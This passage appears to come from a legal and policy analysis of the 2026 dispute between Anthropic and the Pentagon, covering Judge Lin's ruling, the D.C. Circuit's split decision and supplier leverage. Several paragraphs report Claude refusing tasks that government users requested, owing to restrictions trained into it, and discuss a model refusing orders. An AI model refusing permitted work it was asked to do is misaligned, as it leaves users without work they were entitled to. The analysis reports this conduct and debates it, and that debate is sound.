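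The government argued that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused the clause without commenting publicly. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, and the government acted only after the refusal. Hegseth's ultimatum partly supports this argument, because he made the designation depend on whether Anthropic accepted the clause, not on whether it stopped its public criticism.

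Lin found stronger evidence of retaliation. The restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and never recorded a supply chain concern. Officials raised one only after the dispute became public. Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement, and Michael cited its increasingly "hostile manner through the press" in his four-page risk assessment. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic.

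Lin also considered whether to apply the more lenient test that courts use when the government acts as an employer or a customer. At a hearing that Parloff (2026) live-blogged in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, the government said it had acted as a contractor, not a regulator. Lin disagreed, reasoning that a customer ends a contract or declines to award one, whereas a permanent government-wide ban and a boycott by private companies are uses of sovereign power. She added that the measures would also fail the lenient test because they went far beyond any security risk the government had identified.

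Lin also held that the designation was unlawful for other reasons. The government had relied on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a law Congress passed in 2010 to protect national security systems from an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert them. She read the law as covering hidden attacks, not open disagreement about contract terms. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that the company could not access or change a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. Lin found no reason to think it would, and noted that the Pentagon tested each new model before using it.

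She also faulted the procedure, because the government had given Anthropic no chance to correct these mistakes beforehand and had not explained why milder measures would not work. The security rationale later became harder to believe, because by April the White House was discussing ways to work with Anthropic on its newest model, Mythos.

Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and dismissed its claims against agencies that had taken no relevant action or only interim steps.

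### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and dissent

The government had also designated Anthropic under a second law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which Congress passed in 2018 to protect federal supply chains. Companies must challenge such exclusions directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, as *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey 2026) explains. In April that court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in military procurement during an active conflict (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

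On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. As Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, they found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that continuing to use Claude created a security risk covered by the law. They noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested, and that the two sides had disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation.

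The majority also rejected the free-speech claim. In its view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential, not because Anthropic supported more regulation of AI. The majority found that the company received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion. It thought the president and the secretary of war should decide how to balance the competing risks.

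Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the meaning of "supply chain risk". The 2018 Act covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system so as to deny, disrupt or manipulate its operation. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, describes the disagreement in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The majority read "manipulate" as skilfully controlling something and "deny" as declining to allow something, so Anthropic's conduct could meet the definition without a bad motive.

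Henderson thought that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who subvert systems by deception. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a security risk once it is able and willing to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Her objection applies well beyond AI, because suppliers often limit how customers use their products. If refusal alone justifies exclusion, the Pentagon can also worsen a supplier's fallback in later disagreements over terms, since a supplier that refuses could lose contractors' military business.

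### How far the rulings conflict

The courts were reviewing different decisions under different laws:

| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law used for the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Other measures under review | The president's order and the ban on all dealings | None |
| Does the law require hostile intent? | Yes, it concerns covert subversion by an adversary | No, according to the majority; yes, according to Henderson |
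| Why the government acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation and wider measures unlawful | Designation upheld |

The government itself stressed the difference between the laws, telling the D.C. Circuit that the two designations were distinct actions, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

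The ultimatum shows why the choice of law matters. Hegseth indicated that Anthropic could avoid the designation by signing. That makes little sense if the danger was sabotage, because a saboteur would sign too. If the danger was instead that Anthropic's restrictions would stop the military from using Claude, signing would remove it. The ultimatum therefore undermines a designation based on hidden hostility but fits the majority's reading of the 2018 Act quite well.

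The statutes only partly explain why the courts differed. Both courts considered whether the government had retaliated for speech, and Lin applied her finding to the § 3252 designation as well as to the wider measures. One could partly reconcile the rulings by supposing that Anthropic's refusal alone would have led the Pentagon to exclude Claude from its own work, and that anger at the public criticism led officials to go much further. On that view, excluding Claude was a legitimate outside option and the further measures were a penalty. But Lin thought the designation was also part of the penalty, so the courts still disagree.

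Together, the rulings let the Pentagon stop buying Claude and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but they do not let the Pentagon bar those contractors from dealing with Anthropic in their other business. Neither court ruled on whether the government could force Anthropic to supply Claude.

This may change. On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, either with the same three judges or with the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (20 November 2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's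 appeal against Lin's March injunction had been on hold while the D.C. Circuit considered the case before it. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported in August that the government was likely to appeal against Lin's final judgment too.

### The supplier's restrictions as leverage

The government's main argument about bargaining is that Anthropic was the one applying pressure. Hegseth accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the government, makes the point more moderately in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when it depends on a supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses".

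The Pentagon's objection has some merit. Once an army has built its planning around one company's model, the company gains leverage it didn't have when the contract began. Elected governments are supposed to control the armed forces, and voters can't remove a chief executive. Michael said that Anthropic had proposed in December 2025 that the Pentagon call it in real time to request exceptions to its exclusions. Even if the company answered quickly, many officers would dislike having to ask. Lawfare criticized the designation but agreed that Claude raised some real concerns about supplier reliability.

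Anthropic's refusal nevertheless passes the main tests for an outside option. A company doesn't ordinarily owe anyone a product for every lawful purpose, and Anthropic wasn't stopping the Pentagon from buying or building another system. It also seems to have wanted the exclusions for their own sake, since it kept them despite the risk of losing billions of dollars in revenue. It offered to help with a transition, which is evidence that it wasn't exploiting the military's dependence. The argument about leverage would be much stronger if Anthropic had threatened to withdraw Claude in the middle of an operation, or if no other company could supply a comparable model.

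The effect of a restriction also depends on how the supplier enforces it. Lin found that the usage policy for the military was purely contractual, and that Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor technically enforce the policy, so it might not learn of a breach. If a restriction is trained into the model, however, the model itself may refuse an order. The D.C. Circuit majority emphasised such refusals. Lin attributed one, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, to the agency's use of the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic helped to fix the problem.

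A negotiation over contractual limits can turn into one over the alignment target. If the contract allowed "all lawful uses" but Claude still declined to help with surveillance, the Pentagon would presumably ask Anthropic to retrain the model. Anthropic would already have changed what the Pentagon was permitted to ask for, and would then have to decide whether to change what Claude was willing to do.

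### Retaliation and general regulation

The government could instead have set rules for every AI supplier. Hegseth's January memorandum came close by requiring the "any lawful use" clause in all Pentagon contracts for AI services. If the Pentagon had applied the memorandum and declined to renew Anthropic's contract, the company would have lost a customer on the same terms as any other supplier that refused. The measures of 27 February named only Anthropic and came a day after its chief executive's public refusal.

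Legislation has further advantages. Congress would have to debate a rule openly, and companies and the public could argue against it before it took effect. The rule's supporters would also have to impose the same burden on companies they liked. A general law applies whether or not a particular company makes a concession, so it is usually not a threat to that company, even if it worsens the company's fallback. Officials can still threaten a company with legislation, for instance by promising to drop a bill if the company changes its model.

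Congress could also settle part of the underlying dispute, because its laws help determine which uses are lawful. If it banned the AI surveillance that worried Amodei, the Pentagon's clause would no longer permit that surveillance, and Anthropic would have less reason to insist on a separate exclusion. If Congress expressly authorised it, Anthropic could still decline to supply it, but would find it harder to argue that lawmakers had overlooked the problem.

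General rules can still be harmful or unfair. The Constitution forbids Congress from punishing named people or companies without a trial, but lawmakers can write a neutral-sounding rule that affects only one company. A rule that applies to every company can also go further than retaliation against one. For example, a law requiring every AI developer to supply the military without restrictions would take away every developer's option to refuse.
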